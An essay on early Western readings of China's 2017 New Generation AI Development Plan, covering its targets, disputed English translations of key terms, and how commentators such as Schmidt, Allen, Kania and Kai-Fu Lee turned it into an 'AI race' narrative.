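# Early Western interpretations of China's AI ambitions, 2017 to 2019

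## The 2017 plan and its first readers in English

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and by 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center". Over the next two and a half years Western analysts, technology executives and officials, most of them American, translated the plan and argued over what it showed about Chinese ability and intentions. Some concluded that China was on course to overtake the United States, and many called the contest an "AI arms race". Others replied that the alarmed readers overestimated Chinese technology or misunderstood Chinese aims. The first two target years have passed, so much of what both camps wrote can now be checked.

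### What a State Council plan is

In *China's Industrial Policymaking Process*, Ahrens (2013) described how a national policy is usually made. Ministry officials write a draft, a working group brings in other ministries, research institutes and companies send comments, and the State Council approves the result. The resulting text is often vague. Ministries then write narrower measures, which local governments interpret. In the notice that opens *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council accordingly asks provincial governments, ministries and other central bodies to implement the plan carefully.

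Vagueness in such a text can be deliberate. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang argues that Beijing mixes clear and ambiguous instructions to give local officials room to experiment. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025) build on her argument in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*. They sorted passages from 337,056 central directives, dated 1949 to 2023, into five kinds, including flat prohibitions, orders under heavy pressure and passages that leave the reader to decide.

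Plans also differ in importance. The economist Naughton (2022) found that they began to proliferate broadly in 2005–2006, and that planners had begun to mark some as priorities. These seem to bring more money from higher levels of government and to bind the agencies that carry them out. The other plans matter too. Heilmann and Melton, in *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*, argued that planning had changed along with the market economy and remained central to almost every field of Chinese policy.

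### What came before it

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London lab DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a board game of Chinese origin. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, and the Chinese authorities stopped the media from covering the match. Two professors who had helped to shape the plan told *The New York Times* that the games galvanised Chinese politicians. Others repeated the remark and compared the games to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The Center for a New American Security in Washington published an article in August 2017 that did both (CNAS 2017), and the Beijing venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee made the same comparison in a text on the Asia Society's website.

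AlphaGo drew attention in the Chinese government. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) notes a workshop in April 2016 at which military researchers discussed what the Lee Sedol match meant for command and decision-making. But the government had begun planning for AI before the match. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, announced an "Internet Plus" programme for AI on 23 May 2016 (Xinhua, *China rolls out three-year program for AI growth*, 2016). The programme carried out a State Council instruction of 2015, according to its full text, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Its aims for 2018 were parity with the rest of the world and a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan, in products such as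 smart appliances, self-driving cars and robots.

Ding traced the methods further back, to a 2006 science and technology plan that had launched sixteen "megaprojects". Chinese planners were also following US policy. The Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI in October 2016, and some analysts saw similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. AlphaGo probably better explains why AI rose so quickly among China's priorities than why it was a priority at all.

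The other immediate forerunner was "AI 2.0". Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering set out the idea in December 2016 in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016). He argued that the field was entering a new stage, whose themes included big data, crowd intelligence, human-machine hybrids and autonomous systems. In February 2017 the government added AI 2.0 to fifteen existing megaprojects for 2030. Megaproject status usually brings large grants, tax credits and technical standards, though Ding also reported a cynical view that megaprojects merely repackage existing ministry programmes. Much of Pan's vocabulary reappears in the July plan. At the end of June the science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters that a national strategy was on its way, according to *China intending to take lead with national AI plan* (Ma and Zhang, 2017).

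### The targets

The State Council set out three steps. The wording here follows *Full Translation* (2017), the most cited English version, by DigiChina, which was then a project at the think tank New America.

| Year | Technical goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with globally advanced levels | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
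| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

The plan's yuan figures are goals for gross output, which Ding defined as an industry's sales to final users plus its sales to other industries. The 150 billion yuan is not a government budget, and the plan gives no total for public spending. In 2017 MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* reported a government pledge to invest about $15 billion in AI by 2018. That is roughly 100 billion yuan, the market size in the 2016 programme, so the reported pledge was probably a sales target mistaken for planned spending.

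Ding conceded that "core" AI is a fuzzy category. Judging by the 2016 programme, it includes general-purpose work such as deep learning research, chips, sensors and computer vision, while smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots count as related industries. Ding compared the first target with a market research firm's estimate of about 15 billion yuan for Chinese AI in 2017, and concluded that the State Council was asking for tenfold growth in three years. The drafters may have used a different baseline, which would change the multiple.

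The plan also set a timetable for regulation, which called for the first ethical norms in some areas by 2020, the first laws and a capacity to assess and control AI security by 2025, and a fuller body of law by 2030. The State Council's later *Opinions on Deeply Implementing the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2025) set adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

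### What the drafters said China lacked, and who was to fix it

The 2017 plan ranked China second in the world in AI papers and patents, and first in speech and visual recognition. It also listed several deficiencies. China had no major original results in basic theory or core algorithms, and it was short of high-end chips, key equipment, materials and software. Chinese institutes and companies lacked international influence, and the supply of top researchers was "far from meeting demand".

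Few early press reports paid much attention to this passage, but specialists did. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, took it as a sign that Chinese planners knew where China was behind, since the government was directing its efforts at theory and semiconductors in particular. The list is hardly neutral, though, because officials who want money for research have a reason to describe the gaps it would fill.

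Those officials worked mainly in the Ministry of Science and Technology. The plan put the implementation office there, and by November 2017 the office had fifteen other agencies as members. The ministry also set up an advisory committee under Pan Yunhe, made up mostly of academicians, with seats for Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the chip start-up Horizon Robotics. As Triolo and Goodrich explained, the ministry controlled most of the central government's research funding, while the planning commission could grant subsidies on its own authority and had at least as much influence. The government also assigned leading companies a field each. The South China Morning Post's *Made in China 2025* (2018) lists self-driving cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and voice for iFlytek.

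In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which was competing for authority over AI, published its own three-year action plan for 2018 to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) lists four tasks: smart products, the underlying hardware and software, intelligent manufacturing, and supporting infrastructure such as training data and test standards. The plan's numerical targets are far easier for an outsider to test than a phrase such as "world-leading". By 2020 face recognition in complex moving scenes was to detect more than 97 per cent of faces and identify more than 90 per cent correctly. Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96 per cent, and machine translation between Chinese and English more than 85 per cent. The ministry also wanted mass-produced chips that could perform 128 trillion arithmetic operations a second at 16-bit precision.

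### Ingredients of AI strength, and two Chinese terms

Western analysts mostly judged China's AI by its inputs. Machine learning, the method behind AlphaGo and nearly all later systems, adjusts a program's internal numbers step by step until its output fits a goal or a large set of examples. Chips do the arithmetic, and data supply the examples. Researchers devise the procedure, and companies pay for much of the work and find uses for it. Ding treated these four inputs as the drivers of national AI capability. MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, organised its online guide to Chinese AI around similar "building blocks", including talent and start-ups, and planned to add semiconductors as a fifth. A country can lead in one input and trail badly in another, so any overall ranking depends on how much weight the analyst gives to each, and much of the later disagreement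 about China was over these weights.

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. It is one of the plan's six main tasks and receives the shortest treatment, a single paragraph, although national defence also appears in the goals for 2025 and 2030. The State Council called for regular contact between universities, companies and the arms industry, for the transfer of AI technology in both directions, and for the use of AI in command, military simulation and equipment. DigiChina's translators called the policy "military-civilian integration".

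"Intelligentization" is the English translation of *zhinenghua*, the building of AI into the economy, government and armed forces. In the 2017 plan, it is the stage after digitisation and networking. The planning commission had already used the word in 2016 for household appliances and security cameras. Chinese military writers also use it for the form of warfare they expect to follow today's "informatized" warfare, which is dominated by networks and information. A reader who knows the term only from military journals will therefore think the industrial policy is more threatening than it was meant to be.

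### The first readers

Some early press coverage used the language of war. Axios titled its 2017 report on the plan *China declares AI war with U.S.*, although the plan's drafters had written about international competition and had not declared a war.

The first close reading came on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the plan's release, when DigiChina published a translation with commentary. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania, a specialist in the Chinese military. Their commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), already contains both sides of the later argument. Creemers warned against seeing the plan as merely "a Chinese ploy for world domination" and pointed to domestic problems such as the cost of health care in an ageing country.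 Kania thought China might lead the coming AI revolution and potentially surpass the United States.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also published an analysis that month, which presented the plan as old-fashioned central planning with unusual ambition. CNAS, where Kania also worked, concentrated on defence. In February 2019 it published a report by Gregory Allen, who had attended conferences and meetings in China. Ding wrote his study at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to correct what he called myths about Chinese AI.

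Technology executives and the American defence establishment instead used the plan as evidence in an argument about what the United States should do. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had cited it as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States. Senior military officers and AI entrepreneurs presented it as a sign that their country was losing the "space race" of the century.

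Relations between the United States and China were worsening when the plan's first English-language readers wrote about it. The Trump administration put rivalry with China and Russia at the centre of American policy in its National Security Strategy of December 2017 and its National Defense Strategy of January 2018. Made in China 2025, a State Council programme of 2015 for advanced manufacturing, became a main grievance in the trade war of 2018. It was hard to keep AI out of that dispute because China's industry ministry had written its AI action plan to serve both Made in China 2025 and the 2017 plan.

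The few specialists worked closely together. Kania and Triolo also translated the industry ministry's plan, with Webster as editor. Ding thanked Kania and Goodrich for comments and referred readers to the New America translation. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) thanked Ding and all four of DigiChina's original translators for putting Chinese documents into English. When their reports agree on what the plan contains, they are often relying on the same English text.

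## How the plan was translated and retold

Most Western readers knew the 2017 plan only in English. In some English versions, the plan's best-known sentence says that China aims to become one of the world's main centres of AI innovation by 2030, while in others it says the most important one. Executives and journalists then summarised the plan for people who would not read it, and several of their summaries made stronger claims than any translation.

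### The English versions

*China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), from China's State Council, summarised the plan in English on the day of its release. Zhang reported it the same evening in *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (2017) for China Daily, a state-run newspaper. On 21 July, McDonald translated the plan's sentence about its 2030 goal in *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* (2017) for the Associated Press. Elsa Kania, who soon became one of DigiChina's translators, discussed the plan that month in *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), published in The Diplomat.

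Two groups outside China produced full translations of the plan. DigiChina published one and invited readers to send corrections. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs published the other, *New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), by the scholar Flora Sapio with a research assistant and an intern.

| Version | Date | What China was to become by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
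| China's State Council | 20 July 2017 | "a global innovation center in this field" |
| Zhang, China Daily | 20 July 2017 | "an innovation center of artificial intelligence" |
| McDonald, Associated Press | 21 July 2017 | "a principal world center for artificial intelligence innovation" |
| Kania in The Diplomat | July 2017 | "premier global AI innovation center" |
| DigiChina | 1 August 2017 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" |
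| Foundation for Law and International Affairs | 2017 | "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" |

DigiChina's translation circulated most widely. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reprinted it in its series *In Their Own Words*. In October 2018 DigiChina's editor, Graham Webster, changed "Next Generation" in the title to "New Generation", which is closer to the Chinese. He left the rest of the August 2017 translation unchanged, so its minor errors stayed in circulation.

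### One main centre or several

The State Council wrote that by 2030 China should 成为世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "become world *zhuyao* artificial intelligence innovation centre". *Zhuyao* can mean "main", "major", "principal" or "primary". It marks the more important members of a group, whether there is one or several. Chinese has no articles, and most nouns look the same in the singular and the plural, so the phrase doesn't show how many such centres are meant. The drafters could have added *zhi yi* ("one of") or *zui* ("most") but used neither.

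An English translator has to choose between "a main centre", which allows that the United States could be another, perhaps a bigger one, and "the main centre", which ranks China first. Kania's "premier" is stronger than either.

Elsewhere, the plan uses *zhuyao* in both senses. The opening chapter refers to the *shijie zhuyao* developed countries, meaning more than one, and both translation teams rendered this as "the world's major developed countries". The plan's goal for 2025 is for AI to be the *zhuyao* force behind industrial upgrading, which both teams translated as "the main driving force".

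A closer parallel is a May 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping told Chinese scientists that the country must become a *shijie zhuyao kexue zhongxin*, the same construction with "science" in place of "artificial intelligence innovation". The official English edition, *Make China a Global Center for Science and Innovation* (Xi, 2021), translates this as "a major world center for science and innovation". Other versions used "the" instead of "a". The German research institute MERICS wrote "the world's main scientific center" in *Xi speech reminds cadres that China is staying the course*, and the state newspaper Global Times also used "the" in *President Xi calls for efforts to build China into the world's major science center* (2021). DigiChina's translators, who again included Creemers, Kania and Triolo, titled their version *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science and High Ground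 for Innovation* (Xi, 2021), but wrote "the world's main center of science" in the text itself.

Party translators have a reason to make Chinese aims sound modest abroad, but they did so only in parts of this speech. In DigiChina's translation, Xi tells scientists to "seize the commanding heights of technological competition", while in the official version he tells them to "gain an edge". Yet the official translators also wrote that China would "catch up with and eventually surpass advanced countries". DigiChina's version of that passage is milder, with China moving from following, to running alongside, to leading in important fields.

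The stronger reading of the AI plan also has some support. Its drafters already placed China second in AI papers and patents, so "a major centre" looks like an easy goal to set thirteen years ahead, though the weaknesses they listed make it less easy. Chinese state media have also used the stronger wording. In July 2020, China Daily (2020) summarised a journal article by twelve Chinese university and industry experts as forecasting that China would become "the top AI innovation center in the world by 2030".

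The Associated Press wording, "a principal world center", is probably the safest translation. "Primary" is a legitimate meaning, but "the world's primary" implies a single leading centre, while the Chinese could also mean one of several. DigiChina's translators did not explain why they chose "primary", and their only note is about the nickname of an older megaproject. The choice seems to have attracted little scholarly discussion since. By February 2018 Triolo and Goodrich were calling the "primary" centre an "attention-grabbing goal" without mentioning that another translation was possible.

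DigiChina's translation of the sentence also omits the qualifier *zongti*, "overall" or "on the whole". The State Council wanted Chinese theory, technology and applications to be world-leading overall, so China could meet the goal while trailing in some branches of AI. China Justice Observer (2017), a website on Chinese law, kept the qualifier, writing that they "will generally be world-leading".

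Even "world-leading" is vaguer than it sounds in English, since several countries can reach that level. The plan used the same adjective for Chinese speech and image recognition in 2017, when American companies were also very strong in both.

### "Leading" and "advanced"

The two full translations also differ on industry. In DigiChina's version, the competitiveness of China's AI industry will reach "the world-leading level" by 2030. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs translates the phrase as "the international advanced level", which is much weaker. DigiChina's version is right, because the Chinese is *guoji lingxian shuiping*, "internationally leading level".

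In Chinese official prose, *lingxian* ("leading") ranks above *xianjin* ("advanced"). The State Council used *xianjin* for 2020, when Chinese AI was to be in step with the world's advanced level, and *lingxian* for 2030. A reader of the foundation's translation would conclude that Chinese industry's goal for 2030 was roughly the level Chinese technology was supposed to reach by 2020.

DigiChina's translators made the same mistake elsewhere. The State Council asked for several *guoji lingxian* innovation bases, which DigiChina translated as "internationally advanced", while the foundation correctly used "leading". Because each team mistranslated the same phrase in a different chapter, haste is a more likely cause than an agenda.

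Two other errors in DigiChina's translation bear more directly on how strong China looked. In the passage on Chinese weaknesses, the drafters wrote that China lacked major original results and that the gap was fairly large (*chaju jiao da*) in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and several other areas. DigiChina merged the two statements, so its English version describes China as lacking "major original results" in all those areas and omits the fairly large gap. The foundation's translation kept the gap but exaggerated it as "huge gaps".

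The other slip concerns funding. The State Council encouraged leading companies to set up market-based AI development funds. DigiChina translated these as "marketized AI development bases", probably because the Chinese words for "fund" (*jijin*) and "base" (*jidi*) share their first character. Readers who relied on DigiChina's translation, the most cited English version, would have missed one of the ways China planned to fund AI.

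### "Safety" and "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the plan uses it in both senses, in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). In English, "safety" mostly concerns accidents and harmful side effects, while "security" brings to mind attackers, spies and hostile states.

The State Council wrote that applications of AI should be *anquan kekong*. DigiChina translated this as "secure and controllable", and the foundation translated it as "safe and controllable". China was to build a capacity by 2025 for "AI security assessment" in DigiChina's version and for "safety assessment" in the foundation's. DigiChina also used "safe" elsewhere, translating an almost identical phrase as "safe, reliable, and controllable".

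Context helps a translator only a little, because no single English word fits everything in the chapter on supervision. The chapter begins with national security and official secrets, then turns to employment and social ethics, and later to privacy, cybersecurity and product testing.

The choice between "secure" and "safe" changes what a foreign reader suspects. In an essay written with colleagues, Creemers pointed out that China also regards reliance on foreign technology as a security risk. A reader who remembers this will probably take "secure and controllable" as a preference for Chinese suppliers, while "safe and controllable" sounds like ordinary engineering caution.

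Both teams also wrote that AI could give early warning about "social security" operations. In English, "social security" means pensions and benefits, but the plan's drafters meant public safety, and their sentence ends by mentioning the maintenance of social stability.

### "Robot alienation"

In the chapter on law and ethics, the State Council proposed international research on shared problems such as *jiqiren yihua* and *anquan* supervision. Both teams translated *jiqiren yihua* as "robot alienation", a phrase few English readers can have understood. It might suggest robots that feel estranged, or workers cut off from their jobs by automation.

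*Yihua* literally means "becoming different". It is also the standard Chinese term for alienation in Marx's sense, in which the things people make confront them as a power outside their control. Chinese officials learn this vocabulary in their political training. Applied to robots, the phrase most likely refers to machines that depart from human purposes or turn against the people who built them, and its place next to *anquan* supervision supports this reading. But the Chinese is loose enough that the drafters may also have meant the estrangement of people. "Robots escaping human control" would have been a clearer translation for English readers, though perhaps more definite than the original. "Alienation" is a correct dictionary translation, but because of it, readers looking for Chinese statements about dangerous AI missed the passage.

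### Schmidt's three sentences

On 13 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, spoke at a CNAS conference on AI and global security. He said that he had read China's strategy and that it was "pretty simple", according to the transcript (Schmidt 2017, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*). He summed it up in three sentences, one for each target year, and added that the Chinese government itself had said this.

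"By 2020 they will have caught up" is a fair summary of the first target. The State Council also wanted the industry to be in the first international group by then, and China Daily's Zhang had written "catch up" too. A country can be in step with the "advanced" level and still be behind the leader, but few speakers would explain that distinction.

The claim that "by 2025 they will be better than us" has no basis in the plan. Only some technologies and applications were to reach a world-leading level by then, and Chinese industry was to move into the high end of global value chains, which it could share with American companies. The State Council did not name the United States in the plan or promise to surpass it.

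The third sentence, that by 2030 "they will dominate the industries of AI", is harder to judge. The State Council did want an internationally leading industry, and DigiChina's phrase "the world's primary AI innovation center" is fairly close to what Schmidt said. But "dominate" goes further because it leaves little room for anyone else. Zhang (2017) reported in China Daily that, the day after the release, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, said companies such as Google and Amazon were welcome to open research centres in China. His remark does not prove that China would have been content to share the lead, since the plan treats foreign laboratories and talent partly as resources for China's own rise.

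Schmidt's own forecast was milder than the one he attributed to Beijing. When an audience member asked about the next five years, he assumed that the American lead would continue while China caught up "extremely quickly". He thought the two countries might "possibly" be at the same level in five years, and found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States.

Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), omitted this caution and presented Schmidt's summary of the plan as his own prediction. China's goal for *some* technologies had already become a promise of general superiority.

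### How 2025 became the year of overtaking

Reuters moved the date forward before Schmidt did. On 22 July, ten days before DigiChina published its translation, Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017) reported that China planned to become "a world-leader in artificial intelligence by 2025". A day earlier, McDonald's Associated Press report on the same newly released plan had correctly given "major breakthroughs" as the goal for 2025 and world leadership as the goal for 2030.

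The earlier date is easy to explain, because the sentence about 2025 contains the words "world-leading level", and a hurried writer could arrive at what Reuters printed just by dropping *bufen* ("some"). In a loose sense, a country with a few world-leading technologies is "a" world leader. Reuters also reported several of the shortages the State Council had listed, so its readers heard about Chinese weaknesses too.

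Others repeated the earlier date. CFR's August 2017 essay described China's AI industry as a "world leader" by 2025 and a "premier innovation center" by 2030. Three weeks after Schmidt's talk, CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) introduced his argument by stating that China had announced it "would lead the world in AI technology by 2025". This is further from the Chinese text than the Reuters line, because it rules out the equals that a world leader may have.

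Writers who kept the plan's 2030 date often made its goal more ambitious. The database Global Trade Alert (2017) recorded that China aimed to be the "unquestioned world leader". The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* described the plan as a national programme to overtake the United States. A commentary published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, correctly quoted the word "primary" but also said China had the "explicit goal of attaining AI supremacy in just a few years".

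### Translation or paraphrase?

Paraphrase caused most of the distortion. If DigiChina had written "a major AI innovation center", Schmidt's sentence about 2030 would have been harder to defend, but the change would not have affected the claim about 2025, which no translation supports. Reuters made its error before DigiChina had published anything.

The translators did not draw the alarming conclusion from their own wording either. In their accompanying essay, Triolo and Webster expected Chinese efforts to be among the world leaders in several types of AI application by 2030. They doubted that one country could lead in AI as a whole, because many applications depend on local language and data. For example, a Chinese company with the world's best Chinese-language software might not be able to sell it in English.

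English readers quoted the phrase "the world's primary AI innovation center", which made the stronger retellings easier to believe, though it is impossible to measure by how much. Wording was only one factor. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a later article, dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017 and notes that technology and defence circles took up the plan at once. People who wanted Washington to spend more on AI had little reason to look for the mildest translation.

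Those who took the plan as a challenge can fairly reply that its ambition does not depend on *zhuyao*. In the first paragraph, the State Council wrote of building China's "first-mover advantage" (*xianfa youshi*). The goals for 2030 include "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", where "commanding heights" translates *zhigaodian*, a military term for high ground from which an army can control the surrounding area. The drafters also called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to lead new trends in AI development worldwide. Both translation teams used "first-mover advantage" and "commanding heights", so neither team invented these phrases.

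Phrases like these are common in Chinese planning, and Creemers warned that the drafters had included some wording to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy rather than to affect policy. That is a reason not to treat every slogan as an operational goal. But a government that wants to reach the commanding heights before others is competing with them, and Western readers could see that even in an accurate translation.

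## The case that China was racing to dominate AI

Proponents of the race reading thought China was competing to overtake the United States in AI and had a good chance of succeeding. They based this on more than the plan's wording. They believed that Beijing had a workable strategy while Washington had none, and that AI had reached a stage where China's strengths would matter more than America's. They also had figures that showed China gaining. Most of them thought the United States could stay ahead if it changed course in time, so they also meant their forecasts to urge that change.

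### A strategy in Beijing, none in Washington

Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania made an early and influential version of the argument in *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, a Foreign Policy article published in September 2017. They compared the State Council's plan with the Obama administration's three reports on AI and found much the same measures in both, including long-term research funding, ties between government and technology companies, training for specialists, and preparation for job losses. They argued that a government gains nothing by being original and that the important question was which country would carry out the policies, which they feared would be China.

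Much of Allen and Kania's evidence concerned money. The Trump administration had proposed to cut AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 per cent, to $175 million. In 2014 China had announced a semiconductor fund of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, and by their account it had made a third of that available by 2017. They expected China to treat AI similarly. But this compares one agency's research budget with an investment fund for a whole industry, and other analysts disputed the fund's size. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding wrote in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review in Foreign Affairs, that the fund had invested only $12 billion.

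Allen and Kania also doubted that the US government could get help from the country's best companies. They wrote that when Google bought DeepMind, it had to agree to keep DeepMind's research out of military and government surveillance work. Chinese firms had fewer objections to such work, and military-civil fusion gave them reasons to cooperate. Tsinghua University had announced a laboratory for military-civil fusion, and Baidu was leading a national deep-learning laboratory whose partners included Beihang University, a centre of military aerospace research. The United States could therefore have the better AI industry and still end up with the weaker military AI.

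The two authors conceded that China was not yet the overall leader and that its AI workforce was far smaller and less experienced than the American one. Half of the ten largest employers of AI specialists in China were American companies. If the Chinese plan closely resembled a White House programme, as their comparison suggests, its existence is weak evidence of an unusual drive for dominance. It does support their narrower point that China might carry out the shared programme better than the United States.

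Eric Schmidt made the same complaint about American strategy at the CNAS conference in November 2017. He compared the situation to the years after Sputnik, when the government founded NASA, and to the construction of the interstate highways, which had a military purpose and enriched the whole country. He did not care whether Washington acted out of fear or ambition. He called for visas for foreign scientists, including Iranians, and more money for basic research, and he rejected copying Chinese policy.

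Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was in the audience. He told a reporter afterwards that Schmidt's call for a national AI strategy had reminded him of Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's threat, "We will bury you", according to Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now*. Work wanted the government to pay for the education of promising AI students, who would then serve in a reserve corps while working for companies such as Facebook. He was also struck by an estimate, which he described as Chinese, that AI could raise China's economic growth by 26 per cent by 2030. The accounting firm PwC had published the same figure for China that June, so the estimate was probably not Chinese.

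The reporter asked whether Americans would make such an effort without a shock. Work replied that the country would be too far behind if it waited for its Sputnik moment. In December, Allen, then an adjunct fellow at CNAS, explained that Sputnik had shown Americans both that rocketry mattered and that they were behind in it. AlphaGo's victory had taught China the same two lessons about AI, but the United States had received no comparable warning because it was still ahead. Allen called Chinese dominance "not only credible but likely" unless American policy changed massively.

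Allen later qualified the alarm in a February 2019 report for CNAS, writing that prevailing American commentary on Chinese AI was far from what he had come to believe were the facts. He still believed that Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders considered AI critical to future military and economic power.

### Why the next stage might favour China

Allen, Schmidt and Work mostly argued about policy, but Kai-Fu Lee set out a theory of why China would do well whatever the US government did in his book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018. Lee was born in Taiwan and trained as an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. He had run Google's business in China before becoming a venture capitalist in Beijing.

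Lee's theory starts from the view that recent progress in AI rested almost entirely on deep learning, a family of methods loosely inspired by networks of brain cells, and that most of the hard abstract research was finished. He argued that AI was passing from an "age of discovery" to an "age of implementation", in which engineers need only be competent, as Fortune (2018) summarised the book. Lee told a conference that November that the global race was about who could "implement faster and better" (Barrett, 2018, *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race*). On this view, the American lead in elite researchers mattered less.

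Lee called China "the Saudi Arabia of data". He argued that once a country has enough computing power and engineering talent, the quantity of data decides how accurate an algorithm will be. China had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, and they left records of much more of their lives because they used WeChat, Tencent's messaging application, to book doctors, file taxes and pay for almost everything.

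Data are of little use without companies that can exploit them, and Lee drew on his knowledge of Chinese business to describe those companies. Because intellectual property protection was weak, rivals quickly copied any good idea. A company survived by building something expensive and messy that others could not easily copy. Dianping began as a restaurant review site and later ran its own payment system and a fleet of scooter couriers. The American site Yelp relied mainly on restaurants to make deliveries and later went back to focusing on reviews. In a passage quoted in SuperSummary's *AI Superpowers*, Lee called the entrepreneurs who survived this competition the "secret sauce" of China's age of implementation.

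The last ingredient is a helpful state. Lee described the Chinese approach as "techno-utilitarian": the government spends heavily on a technology and accepts some waste for the sake of the overall result. In the excerpt on the Asia Society website, he wrote that Chinese investors responded to the 2017 plan with record spending and supplied 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding that year, exceeding American investors for the first time. But the plan appeared more than halfway through the year, so it cannot explain all of that funding.

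Lee concluded that China would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and deploying AI. But he thought American companies had a sizeable lead in self-driving vehicles and a clear advantage in many business applications, where their data was in more standard forms. Accounts of his views could easily omit these exceptions. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, a notice of a talk Lee gave in New York, he predicted that China could pass the United States in "business AI" in as little as two years, although his book gave the United States the advantage in much of that field.

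Lee's theory depends on the claim that the age of discovery was over. If AI still needed new ideas, the country with the best researchers would keep an advantage that data and determined entrepreneurs could not offset. Zwetsloot and colleagues disputed the claim, noting that the conceptual foundations of deep learning were decades old and that many small and medium-sized innovations had improved it since and were still doing so. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who shared much of Lee's outlook, agreed that the outcome depended on whether AI still needed new ideas. In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest in December 2019, he gave China the advantage if the 2020s were a decade of implementation and the United States the advantage if the main advances came from breakthroughs.

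### The figures

The most cited figures supporting the view that China was racing to dominate AI came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. In March 2019, Cady and Etzioni's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* analysed more than two million academic AI papers published by the end of 2018. China had overtaken the United States in number of papers as early as 2006. Because critics often dismissed Chinese research as plentiful but minor, Cady and Etzioni wanted to know who wrote the papers that other researchers cited.

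The study ranked each year's AI papers by citations and calculated each country's share of the most-cited ones. In the top 10 per cent, the American share fell from 47 per cent in 1982 to 29 per cent in 2018, while the Chinese share rose to 26.5 per cent. The study then fitted a straight line to each country's last five years of figures and extended it. On this projection, China would overtake the United States in 2019 for the most-cited half of all papers, in early 2020 for the top 10 per cent and in 2025 for the top 1 per cent.

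Cady and Etzioni used a rough rule to assign papers to countries. An institution counted as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of eleven names such as Beijing and Tsinghua. A paper counted for a country if it had at least one author from there, so a joint paper could count for both. The rule misplaced some companies, including Alibaba, but .com addresses were rare in the data, so the error was probably small.

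The extrapolation is the weaker part of the method because it rests on only five annual points. The last point relied heavily on estimated citations, since the 2018 papers had been out for little more than a year at most when Cady and Etzioni took their data in February 2019. Etzioni told GeekWire that citations are a lagging indicator because other researchers need time to read a paper and write their own. He and Cady inferred that their results might understate China's rise. But they had not yet tested whether researchers prefer to cite their compatriots, which would inflate the count for a country with many authors. They also found the United States firmly ahead in best-paper awards.

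Press reports made China's projected lead sound closer than it was. MIT Technology Review ran the headline "China may overtake the US with the best AI research in just two years", although the projected date for the top 1 per cent was six years away. Lee thought that "the time horizon is farther out", according to TechNode's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* (2019). *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) objected more broadly that counts of papers do not show how a country benefits from its research, or whether two research communities with close ties are separate competitors.

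Cady and Etzioni's study was good evidence that Chinese research was improving but poor evidence that the 2017 plan was responsible. They pointed out that the growth had begun more than a decade before the plan.

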